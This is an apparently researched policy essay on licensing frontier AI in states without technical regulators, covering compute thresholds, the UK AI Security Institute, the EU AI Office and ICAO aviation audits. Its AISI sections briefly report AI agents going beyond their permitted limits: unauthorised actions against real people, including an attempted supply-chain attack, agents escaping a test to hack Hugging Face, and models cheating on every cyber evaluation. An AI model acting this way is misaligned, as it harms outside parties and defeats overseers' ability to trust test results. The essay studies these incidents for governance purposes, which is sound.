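# Licensing frontier AI in states without a technical regulator

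## What a licensing duty asks of a state

A licensing law forbids an activity to anyone who lacks official permission. States license airlines, banks and nuclear plants. Licensing frontier AI would extend this method to the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose development many researchers think could endanger public safety. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described dangers such as a model that lets a non-expert make a new biological weapon, or one that evades human control by deception. They suggested that governments might license the release of such models and possibly their development, in which case a company would need permission before it started building.

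A government that decides for itself to license AI can choose who needs permission, waive a condition for an investor it wants to attract, or repeal the whole scheme. A treaty duty would remove most of that freedom. Each member state would owe the others a licensing system that meets common minimum criteria, and the others could ask for proof that it works. Even a state with no AI industry would need to look for unlicensed training, since a ban means little if nobody checks for violations.

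No treaty in force requires states to license frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and notes that many existing international initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI contains no duty to license.

### Three licences and their thresholds

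The common criteria could take many forms. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, sketched a version with three licences:

- **The model.** A company needs a licence to develop and release any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ computing operations. Before training starts it tells the regulator about the method, the data and the hardware. The company or a third party assesses the risks. The regulator must be able to check that the project ran on the declared machines, and it controls access to the finished model.
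- **The company.** Any firm that trains models above a certain amount of computation (the authors give no figure) must show that its systems are secure, follow guidance on sharing models and document its past compliance.
- **The data centre.** An operator with more than about 1,000 data-centre-grade chips may not supply computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. It must account for the chips it buys, defend itself against attack, and report customers who train frontier models.

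An international organisation would then certify states, and national regulators would oversee the companies. It would check whether a state has put the rules into its statutes and can reliably enforce them. Certified states could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Trager and colleagues point out that this trade pressure does not strictly need a treaty. With or without a treaty, a state that passed a good law but hired nobody to apply it would fail certification.

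The two numbers in the scheme are fairly consistent with each other. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A thousand such chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing power used in AI, was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That run would take about forty years on the same thousand chips.

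Frontier models and data centres now far exceed the licensing thresholds, although the model threshold was already low when Trager and colleagues proposed it. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, took about twenty times the threshold's computation to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. The computation used in frontier training runs has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and the newest models have probably used more than Grok 4. Data centres have grown as well. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s according to Epoch AI, more than a thousand times the size at which an operator would need a licence.

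Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower licensing thresholds rather than raise them. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, generally below those in domestic rules (10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act, 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order). The choice matters a great deal to a regulator with a handful of staff, because a lower threshold covers more models. Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ by about mid-2025. Its projections count only notable models, and it warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times as high.

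### One application, task by task

Suppose that a foreign company wants to train a frontier model in a data centre on a state's territory. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for the United States modelled on the approval of new aircraft types, describes the licensing process. The company reports how much computation it plans to use. If the amount exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the company needs the regulator's authorisation before training begins. During training, the company and the regulator agree on the requirements the model must meet and the experiments that would show it meets them. The company then runs the experiments, the regulator checks them, and the permission to release the model comes with conditions that continue to apply after release. A state that had to do all this would have seven tasks.

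| Task | Legal power | Skill | Equipment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out that a project exists | Duty on firms and operators to register | Reading permits, customs and electricity data | Satellite images, a chip register | Planning, grid and customs files |
| Checking the declared computation | Power to demand and audit logs | Chip and training engineering | Tools for analysing logs | Chip counts, run records, the machines |
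| Judging security | Power to set standards and refuse a licence | Defence against professional hackers and spies | Testing tools, secure storage | The site, its networks and staff |
| Commissioning and reading model tests | Power to require tests before release | AI evaluation, plus biology and cybersecurity | Enough computing power to run the model | The model, sometimes its internal workings |
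| Setting conditions | Power to attach and change terms | Legal drafting by people who understand the tests | Little | Test results and release plans |
| Inspecting | Power to enter without notice and copy records | Auditing, interviewing | Secure devices | Site, staff, live systems |
| Suspending or punishing | Power to halt, fine and order a recall | Litigation, handling of evidence | A means of confirming a shutdown | Assets or people within reach of the courts |

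The first task, finding the companies that need a licence, is easy when they apply. When they don't, their large data centres are still hard to hide. Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and third-party databases, then studies satellite images and permits. A ministry can add its own electricity and planning records. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Satellite images also don't show who is training which models inside a data centre, so that information has to come from the operator. A company might also split its chips between sites to stay below the threshold, as Trager and colleagues foresaw.

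Chips are harder to track than buildings. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares customs figures for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, and Juniewicz claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Even so, a state could hardly base a register of chips on customs records with a gap that large.

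Checking the declared computation starts with simple arithmetic:

*operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time*

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 95 days at full speed would give 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ implies that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. An inspector who can count chips and days can therefore calculate the most computation a training run could have used. But a company that wanted to stay below a threshold of 10²⁵ could report the same chips and dates and claim that the chips ran at only 15% of their top speed. To refute that claim, the state would need the machines' logs and someone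 who can tell whether they are genuine.

The main security worry is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. *Certified Safe* puts the security check before training because weights can be stolen before the model is released. The regulator is also a security risk. Trager and colleagues warn that officials may learn technical secrets and that intruders may copy the regulator's files, and they accept that some states' cybersecurity may be too weak to protect sensitive data. A company may therefore have a sound reason to withhold its secrets from such a regulator, even if refusing is also convenient for the company.

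A state can pay outsiders to test a model, but interpreting the results is harder to outsource because the tests don't yield a plain pass or fail. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a test can significantly alter a model's score, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute for the view that testing cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposal is among those reviewed, would require the developer to produce positive evidence of safety. The company would then bear the cost of the evidence, but someone working for the state would still have to decide whether to believe it.

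A regulator can approve a model subject to conditions, but each condition gives it something more to inspect. Anderljung and colleagues describe options ranging from unrestricted release to no release, often with safeguards in between, and they want the assessment repeated when new information about the model emerges. *Certified Safe* lists several ways a company might cheat: falsifying its test data, using an unapproved model inside the firm, dropping the required safeguards, or releasing a different model from the one the regulator examined. An inspector who visits once a year with a checklist would probably miss all of these, which is one reason both works recommend protecting whistleblowers.

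The last task is easier during training, when a host government can order the data centre to stop and, if necessary, cut off its electricity. A finished model is a set of files that the company can copy to another country, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. Once the model has been copied abroad, the host can still punish the company for what happened on its territory, but a recall needs the cooperation of the states where the copies are held.

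### Home states and host states

A developer and the data centre it uses may fall under different governments. The developer's home state is where it has its headquarters, and the host state is where the data centre or training run is located. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same split across the AI supply chain. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine of the positions they recorded, while operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnamese-headquartered companies hold one, while operations in Vietnam account for four. They write that neither headquarters nor local operations alone give a government control.

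Few countries are home states. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 26 come from developers in the United States, four from China, two from France and one from Saudi Arabia. The list stops in mid-2025, but a chart by Dror Poleg using Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 still shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover more developers, and possibly a few more countries.

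Hosting is concentrated too, though less so. Since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving nearly a fifth for all other countries. Most of the 96 large data centres in Epoch AI's database are American, including the five with the most computing power. But the fifth largest by electrical power is DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, and the database includes another Malaysian site at Kempas. Malaysia has no developer on the list of 33 models, so it would enter a licensing treaty as a host, and its applicants would be foreign companies. Many more states could be in this position, because a threshold of 1,000 chips covers sites far smaller than any of these.

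Scholefield and colleagues listed AI safety institutes or similar organisations in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If the EU's body counts for all 27 of its members, that makes 32 of the 193 members of the United Nations. The list dates from March 2025, omits China, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, and is probably a few states short. These bodies mostly test models and advise, and governments did not create them to issue licences. Their staff and budgets vary widely.

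### Missing law, missing expertise, missing leverage

People who say that a state "lacks capacity" to regulate AI may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

The state may lack a law that requires companies to get permission to train a model. Without one, even an expert official has no authority to order a company to stop. This gap takes the least work to close, since a parliament can adapt another country's act. It is also the gap a state can most easily pretend to close, by adopting rules that nobody applies.

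A licensing duty requires technical expertise, which takes time to build. Trager and colleagues expect large industrial states such as the US and China to build capable regulators, but consider it infeasible for smaller or less developed states to create or maintain them. Cost is one obstacle. Another is that a small number of private organisations hold most of the knowledge needed to write the standards, and they are also the likely licence applicants. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body monitor firms for any state that asks, while the state keeps the power to punish them.

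A state could have the statute and the engineers and still not get the company's cooperation. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which is more than many governments spend in a year. Companies of this size can build elsewhere, and delay gives them a reason to. Modelling in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* suggests that the speed of bringing a data centre online affects returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do, so a country that adds six months of licensing may lose the project.

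Host states have some leverage over a company because they control the land, the building permit and the grid connection, and a finished data centre cannot be moved. The home state has more, because the company's executives, main assets and parent company are usually within reach of its courts. Training more inspectors does not stop an applicant from going to another state. Common criteria might help if enough states adopted and enforced them, because a company that left one state to avoid a condition would face the same condition in the next.

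## What frontier AI oversight takes in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union already do parts of the work that a licensing treaty would require, although neither licenses frontier AI. Britain has a research institute that tests models with the companies' consent but cannot block a release. The EU has a supervisor that has legal powers over the companies and acts for all 27 member states.

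### Staff, pay and computers at the UK institute

Britain launched the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, originally as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to a progress report on AISI's *Blog*. By mid-2026, AISI's *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing equipment belonging to Britain's public supercomputing programmes. AISI's budget has probably grown since then, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October.

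To hire these people, the government had to depart from its normal pay rules. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for researchers who attack the safeguards on AI models, offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. The civil service base salary is only part of that. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395. The posts are also outside the pay framework for the civil service's other digital specialists. A finance ministry elsewhere would have to allow a similar exception and explain to its other officials why a young engineer earns more than they do.

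Salaries take up a modest share of the £66 million. A hundred people on the top rate would cost about £17 million a year, including the employer's pension contributions but not payroll taxes. That is roughly a quarter of the total, and most staff earn less than the top rate.

Britain can also recruit people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to AISI's *Careers* page, but the usual civil service nationality rules apply to other jobs. Security vetting further limits who can be hired, though not every role needs it. The middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A small state staffing a new regulator with foreign experts would face the same problem if it vetted them as strictly, and a regulator that holds companies' secrets has good reason to be strict.

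Keeping senior people is hard even for AISI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist in mid-2026, was listed as a former chief scientist by November, and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Many of the institute's leaders had come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people also move the other way. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a House of Commons letter from September 2026, the committee chair Chi Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Such conflicts would be harder to avoid in a country with far fewer AI specialists.

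### What one evaluation involved

In December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into by itself. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares this range, called Zero Energy, with an earlier one that simulated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

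Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives more detail. The range imitated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised on it, and experts reviewed the security design. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range. It then ran three OpenAI models with the internet switched off and no human helping them:

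- GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median cost per success was about $168 in computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.
- GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. An infrastructure fault cut off the twelfth. The median cost was $429.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought that more time or different instructions might have changed this.

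The two successful models built their own tools and tested hypotheses about the network, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

Judging by these figures, running a test can cost very little compared with building it. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $2,000. If five people on £105,000 a year had spent the five months on the range, their pay alone would have been almost £220,000. The team size is an assumption, but even one person's pay for those months would have been far more than the cost of the runs.

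The tests also go out of date. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. A range that the best models always beat can still show whether a weaker model has caught up, but it cannot rank the strongest ones. AISI is already planning a new version. A regulator therefore can't buy a set of tests once and use it for ten years.

Running costs may rise as well. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's finding that a model's measured ability depends on how much computation the tester lets it use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on a cyber range. The run cost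 about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. These sums are small, but a complete assessment needs many runs on many tasks, and a regulator that spent too little on testing could mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

A licensing authority could not have decided whether to license GPT-6.2 Astra from this test alone. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also tested them without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. The test therefore measured what the model could do, but a release decision would also depend on how well the safeguards hold, which requires separate tests. OpenAI had already put the model in its top risk category for cybersecurity, and AISI's results supported that rating. OpenAI then released the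 model with tighter safeguards.

Testing dangerous abilities can itself do harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that its AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets an organisation through software or suppliers it relies on. AISI published an account of the incident and changed its security, but said in October that there was more to do. It also found in July that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a tester who looks only at the final score may record an unearned success. If a well-funded institute has these problems, a new regulator with a few staff would be unwise to start with tests of this kind.

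### Access by agreement

AISI could run the Zero Energy test because OpenAI gave it an unreleased version of the model with the cyber safeguards off. AISI has no legal power to demand such access. In a March 2026 answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan described the arrangement as close collaboration with industry that allows information-sharing.

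In return for access, the companies get expertise they would otherwise have to pay for, and AISI's testing has found many vulnerabilities in their models. AISI's approval is probably useful to them too. A ministry with three generalists could offer none of this, so Britain's success with voluntary access is weak evidence that other states could get the same terms by asking.

British politicians have begun to doubt whether consent is enough. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records an October 2025 question to the government about whether it would give the institute binding regulatory functions. In a May 2026 exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that pre-release testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked for a review of the voluntary approach. The minister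 replied that many of those images were already illegal and that talks on further policy continued. Onwurah raised the same question by letter after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The British government has so far only made requests of AI companies. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That expertise could be valuable to a state that has no testers of its own, but a company that shows AISI an unreleased model does not automatically agree to let AISI share what it learns.

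Open-weight models are an exception, since a state can download and test them without anyone's permission. AISI and its American counterpart tested one, Kimi K3, together in July 2026. In separate tests, AISI found that two others, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been four to seven months earlier. But developers have already released these models, so the tests come too late to inform a decision on whether to license them.

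### The EU's pooled supervisor

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes oversight compulsory, while Britain relies on developers' consent. The Act is also the closest existing example of pooled oversight of frontier AI, in which one body does regulatory work for several states.

Under the Act, the European Commission has exclusive power over the developers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build for particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The Act's preamble justifies the Commission's role as a way to make the best use of expertise held at EU level. Central supervision also avoids duplication, since a few companies offer the same models in all 27 countries and each national supervisor would otherwise need its own team to examine them. National officials are well placed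 to supervise recruitment tools and medical devices because they already inspect employers and hospitals, know the local law and speak the language.

Under the Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

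The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for refusing access as well as for breaking the rules on the models themselves. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Those powers are four months old, too new to show how the Office would fare against a company that resisted.

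Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when a model passes the compute threshold, but it does not need a licence to train or release the model. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, wherever they were trained. A state that had to license training on its territory would have to judge a model earlier than the Commission does, with less to examine, and the model might never be sold to its own citizens.

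In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. Only some of them supervise models, because the Office also promotes AI research and innovation. It also buys outside expertise. A 2025 tender offered about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of biological and cyber risks. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can warn the Office about a model that may pose a risk across the EU. Member states can call on the same experts for their own enforcement, but may have to pay a fee.

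The national half of the system has been slower. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least one authority to oversee the product rules in the market and one to supervise the private bodies that certify products. Many states missed the deadline. Some that acted gave the work to existing organisations. Italy, for example, chose its digital and cybersecurity agencies in a law passed that September. Equipping these authorities is harder than naming them. The Act requires each one to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and governments must report to the Commission on its funding and staff every two years.

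In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing part of the Act, citing delays in naming authorities and the lack of finished technical standards. The amendments that followed in 2026 moved the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They also put the AI Office in charge of supervising many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, though national authorities still supervise them in some areas, such as policing and banking.

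The EU is rich, and its members have long practice in applying common rules, yet many of them could not name an authority on time. A treaty with members all over the world would probably face longer delays. One response, as in the 2026 changes, is to give the central body more of the technical work and the states more time for the rest.

The pool helps national authorities most directly by giving them access to information. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This lets an authority in a small member state get information from a company that might have ignored a direct request.

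States outside the EU could copy this design more easily than the AI Office's power over developers. A developer that defies the Office risks losing a market of about 450 million people. EU law also binds companies directly, and EU courts uphold it. Ten small states that set up a joint office would have a shared staff but much less bargaining power than the EU, unless their combined market or the data centres on their territory mattered a lot to the companies.

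### Money, people or access

Money seems the least scarce of the three, at least for a group of states. AISI's £66 million a year would be a heavy burden for a small country, but twenty countries could share it at £3.3 million each. AISI also publishes many of its testing tools for anyone to use, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

People are scarcer, because hiring them takes time even when there is a budget. AISI had political support, special pay and London's AI industry around it, and still took about two years to grow from 30 technical staff to 100. If several states each tried to build such a team, they would compete for the same few hundred specialists with one another and with companies that can pay more. Sharing one team eases the shortage but does not remove the limits of the science. In late November 2026, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant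 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Access to models is probably the scarcest resource for most states, since neither a larger budget nor better staff guarantees it. Britain gets access by being useful to the companies and the EU by controlling a large market, but a state without a technical regulator usually has neither advantage. It could still use its leverage as a host state to make access to the model a condition of the licence, and name an outside body to use that access on its behalf. It should insist on this before construction starts.

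## Aviation: auditing states and helping those that fall short

Common international rules for licensing airlines apply to nearly every country, including many that could never staff a body like AISI or the EU's AI Office. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets these rules under the 1944 Chicago Convention. Each member applies them to its own airlines, airports, pilots and air traffic controllers. In 1999, after a rise in accidents, ICAO launched a programme to audit its members. The auditors check whether a government can supervise its aviation industry, but they don't inspect the airlines.

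Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify states for AI, much as ICAO audits them for aviation. ICAO's 25 years of audits show how weaker regulators respond to them and which parts of regulating they find hardest.

### Eight elements and one score

ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight "critical elements". ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, gives the average score for each.

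| Critical element | What the state must do | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | Pass an aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, sites, staff and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Write detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | Set up an authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Set minimum qualifications for technical staff and keep training them | 48.5% | 63.2% |
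| 5. Guidance and tools | Give inspectors procedures, equipment and transport | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Check that people and companies meet the requirements before they start | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Keep inspecting licence holders afterwards | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | Make sure that problems are fixed on time, by enforcement if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

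The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition ICAO used for these years. Each question belongs to one element and to one area of aviation, such as pilot licensing or airworthiness. If the state cannot produce enough evidence that it complies, the auditors record a "finding" and mark the question unsatisfactory. The state's score is called effective implementation (EI):

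*EI = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100*

Suppose that 190 of the 790 questions don't apply to a country because of the kind of aviation it has. If it satisfies the auditors on 390 of the remaining 600, its EI is 65%. If its parliament then passes laws that satisfy them on another 30, its EI rises to 70%, although the country has hired no more inspectors. ICAO can confirm many such changes from its headquarters, because it accepts documents as proof of new laws and procedures. It has to send a team to confirm that inspections happen. ICAO also calculates a separate EI for the last three elements, which shows whether a state applies its rules.

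Audit questions about designing and building aircraft don't apply to states without an aircraft industry. Most aviation regulators never have to judge whether a new type of aircraft is safe, because the states that build aircraft do it for them. A host state that had to license frontier AI training would have to judge the new technology itself, which is a harder job than most ICAO members have.

### Laws, licences and inspectors

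Across the 159 states that ICAO compared, the average EI rose from 62.47% at the end of 2014 to 68.67% at the end of 2024. ICAO gives a global average of 69% for 2025.

States pass laws more readily than they hire qualified staff to enforce them. In 2024, legislation scored 78.3% and regulations 74.9%, while qualified staff scored 63.21%, surveillance 63.07% and resolving safety issues 57.14%. Licensing scored 74%, almost as high as regulations. Scores drop sharply for the work that follows licensing, when someone has to keep checking the company and make it fix problems. A treaty body that only counted AI licences would miss this weakness.

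The gap is much wider in some regions. The states of Western and Central Africa averaged 82.6% for legislation, close to the 84.5% of Europe and the North Atlantic. But they averaged 35.7% for resolving safety issues, about half the European and North Atlantic average of 70.5%.

States have improved more at staffing than at enforcement. Between 2014 and 2024 the score for qualified staff rose by 14.7 points, more than any other element, and in Western and Central Africa it rose from 34.5% to 61%. The score for resolving safety issues rose by only two points worldwide. This may be because donors can pay for training, but only the state can punish its national airline. About half of states also lack effective authority to make their air traffic services correct safety problems.

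The 63% for qualified staff also understates the shortage, because that element covers qualifications and training, while the number of staff falls under the third element. ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025) gives the results for individual questions. Only 41.71% of states had a satisfactory way of ensuring that their safety authorities have enough people, and 53.51% could attract and keep qualified ones, while 67.57% were satisfactory on funding. People are therefore scarcer than money in aviation too, because airlines, and sometimes other government bodies, pay more. Competition from better-paying employers also led Britain to pay AISI's researchers special allowances.

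A state can raise its score quickly by copying another country's rules, but it then has to keep them up to date. Of the states that borrowed their regulations, 35% have no thorough process for updating them when ICAO amends its standards. In the region covering North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the average score for legislation fell from 80.1% to 74.5% in ten years. AI rules would probably need amending more often than aviation rules, so a borrowed AI law could go out of date faster.

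Audits can also encourage compliance on paper. In air navigation, ICAO found that authorities often base their inspectors' guidance on the audit questions instead of explaining what to verify and how, so inspectors lack usable instructions even though the state has prepared for its audit.

Correcting the problems takes much longer than finding them. ICAO identified 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985, according to *Insight* (2026), its newsletter about the audits. The closed findings may date from earlier years, so the ratio is not a success rate, but it suggests that the backlog is growing. ICAO closes a finding only after the state has resolved every deficiency listed under it and ICAO has verified the evidence.

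ICAO is short of people too. It had 114 active auditors at the end of 2024, 34 of them aged 60 or over, and its own staff cannot meet the demand for their work. It borrows many of its experts from member states, including some on long secondments from Canada, China, the Dominican Republic, Singapore and several others. States asked to postpone ten audits or similar activities in 2022–24, and there were seven postponements in 2025 alone. Six members, including Somalia and Tuvalu, have never had an audit. ICAO is considering whether old results should expire, because some states' scores rest on audits from many years ago.

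### Kyrgyzstan's twenty years

The most serious result of an audit is a "significant safety concern". It means the state's supervision is too weak to ensure that ICAO's standards are applied, though an individual airline may still be safe. ICAO found two such concerns in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, about how the state certified airlines and how it supervised them afterwards.

The problem was at least ten years old by then. According to the Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026), European experts visited Kyrgyzstan in September 2006 and concluded that its aviation authority could not enforce international standards. Most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main place of business in another country. The following month, the EU banned every airline certified in Kyrgyzstan. AI companies might look for an undemanding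 licensing authority in the same way, and a state known for easy licences could end up responsible for companies it knew little about.

ICAO helped Kyrgyzstan under No Country Left Behind, its policy of assisting states that struggle to apply its standards. *Ensuring No Country is Left Behind, resolving significant safety concerns* describes the work, probably favourably, since it was published by Uniting Aviation, ICAO's own news service. The work began in February 2017 with a plan the Kyrgyz government had endorsed, and 11 expert missions followed over the next two years. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent specialists, who trained inspectors on the job and reviewed their handbooks. Training schools in France, Britain and Singapore gave free places on their courses. In all, 15 Kyrgyz inspectors received training.

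The missions were short. One in January 2018 lasted three days, during which ICAO and local inspectors drew up a plan for a state safety programme, the system a government uses to manage aviation risks as a whole (ICAO, 2018).

The authority needed new laws, more money and more inspectors, which experts alone could not provide. ICAO's two most senior officials each met the prime minister to press for or discuss reform. The government changed its aviation laws and increased the authority's funding, and the authority recruited new inspectors. Donor states provided much of the project's resources by lending staff. The rest came from ICAO's regular budget, an assistance partnership and the ICAO Safety Fund (SAFE), to which states contribute voluntarily.

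By May 2019 Kyrgyzstan had resolved both concerns, and its EI in pilot licensing and aircraft operations had risen from 65% to about 72%. The gain was modest for more than two years' work, but the concerns were serious enough to justify the effort.

Neighbouring Kazakhstan took longer. ICAO found two significant concerns there in 2009, and Kazakhstan resolved the last of them in 2016. According to ICAO, the country paid part of the cost, while Portugal, Turkey, Singapore and Ukraine supplied experts. Uniting Aviation's *ICAO EUR/NAT Technical Assistance Programme* describes how two instructors trained Kazakh inspectors on the job by inspecting thirteen airlines with them. This training would be hard to copy for AI. A country with one large data centre might receive a single frontier application in several years, so its inspectors would have to practise abroad.

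A state that cannot build up its own staff can delegate some of the work to another state or a regional body, but it remains responsible and needs people who understand what the delegate reports. According to ICAO, a state that delegates all its accident investigations still needs its own investigation authority, which might have one to three people. AI licensing would probably need more people, since the state would also have to decide on applications and impose penalties.

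### Why governments act

ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines. The United States can do more, because foreign airlines want to fly there. Since 1992 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries' authorities supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. An authority can fail because it lacks adequate laws, expertise, trained staff, guidance for inspectors, or records and continuing surveillance.

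Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, countries that pass the safety assessment are in Category 1 and the others are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer FAA surveillance, but may not add any. Those that don't yet fly there may not start unless they hire aircraft and crews from a properly supervised carrier. The FAA also restricts American airlines from selling seats under their own flight codes on Category 2 airlines' flights.

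Freezing flights at their current level puts pressure on the government without cutting the country off. An airline that wants to grow has a reason to demand a better regulator, and it probably has more influence with the finance ministry than an audit report does.

In its first assessments, the FAA found two-thirds of authorities deficient, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). By 2024, 78 countries were in Category 1 and five were in Category 2, according to Broderick's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*. Part of the improvement may be due to the FAA removing countries from its list when their airlines have no business with the United States. Costa Rica is a clearer case of improvement. It had been in Category 1 since 1996, Flight Safety Foundation reported, but the FAA downgraded it after an assessment in October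 2018. By April 2025 it was back in Category 1, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

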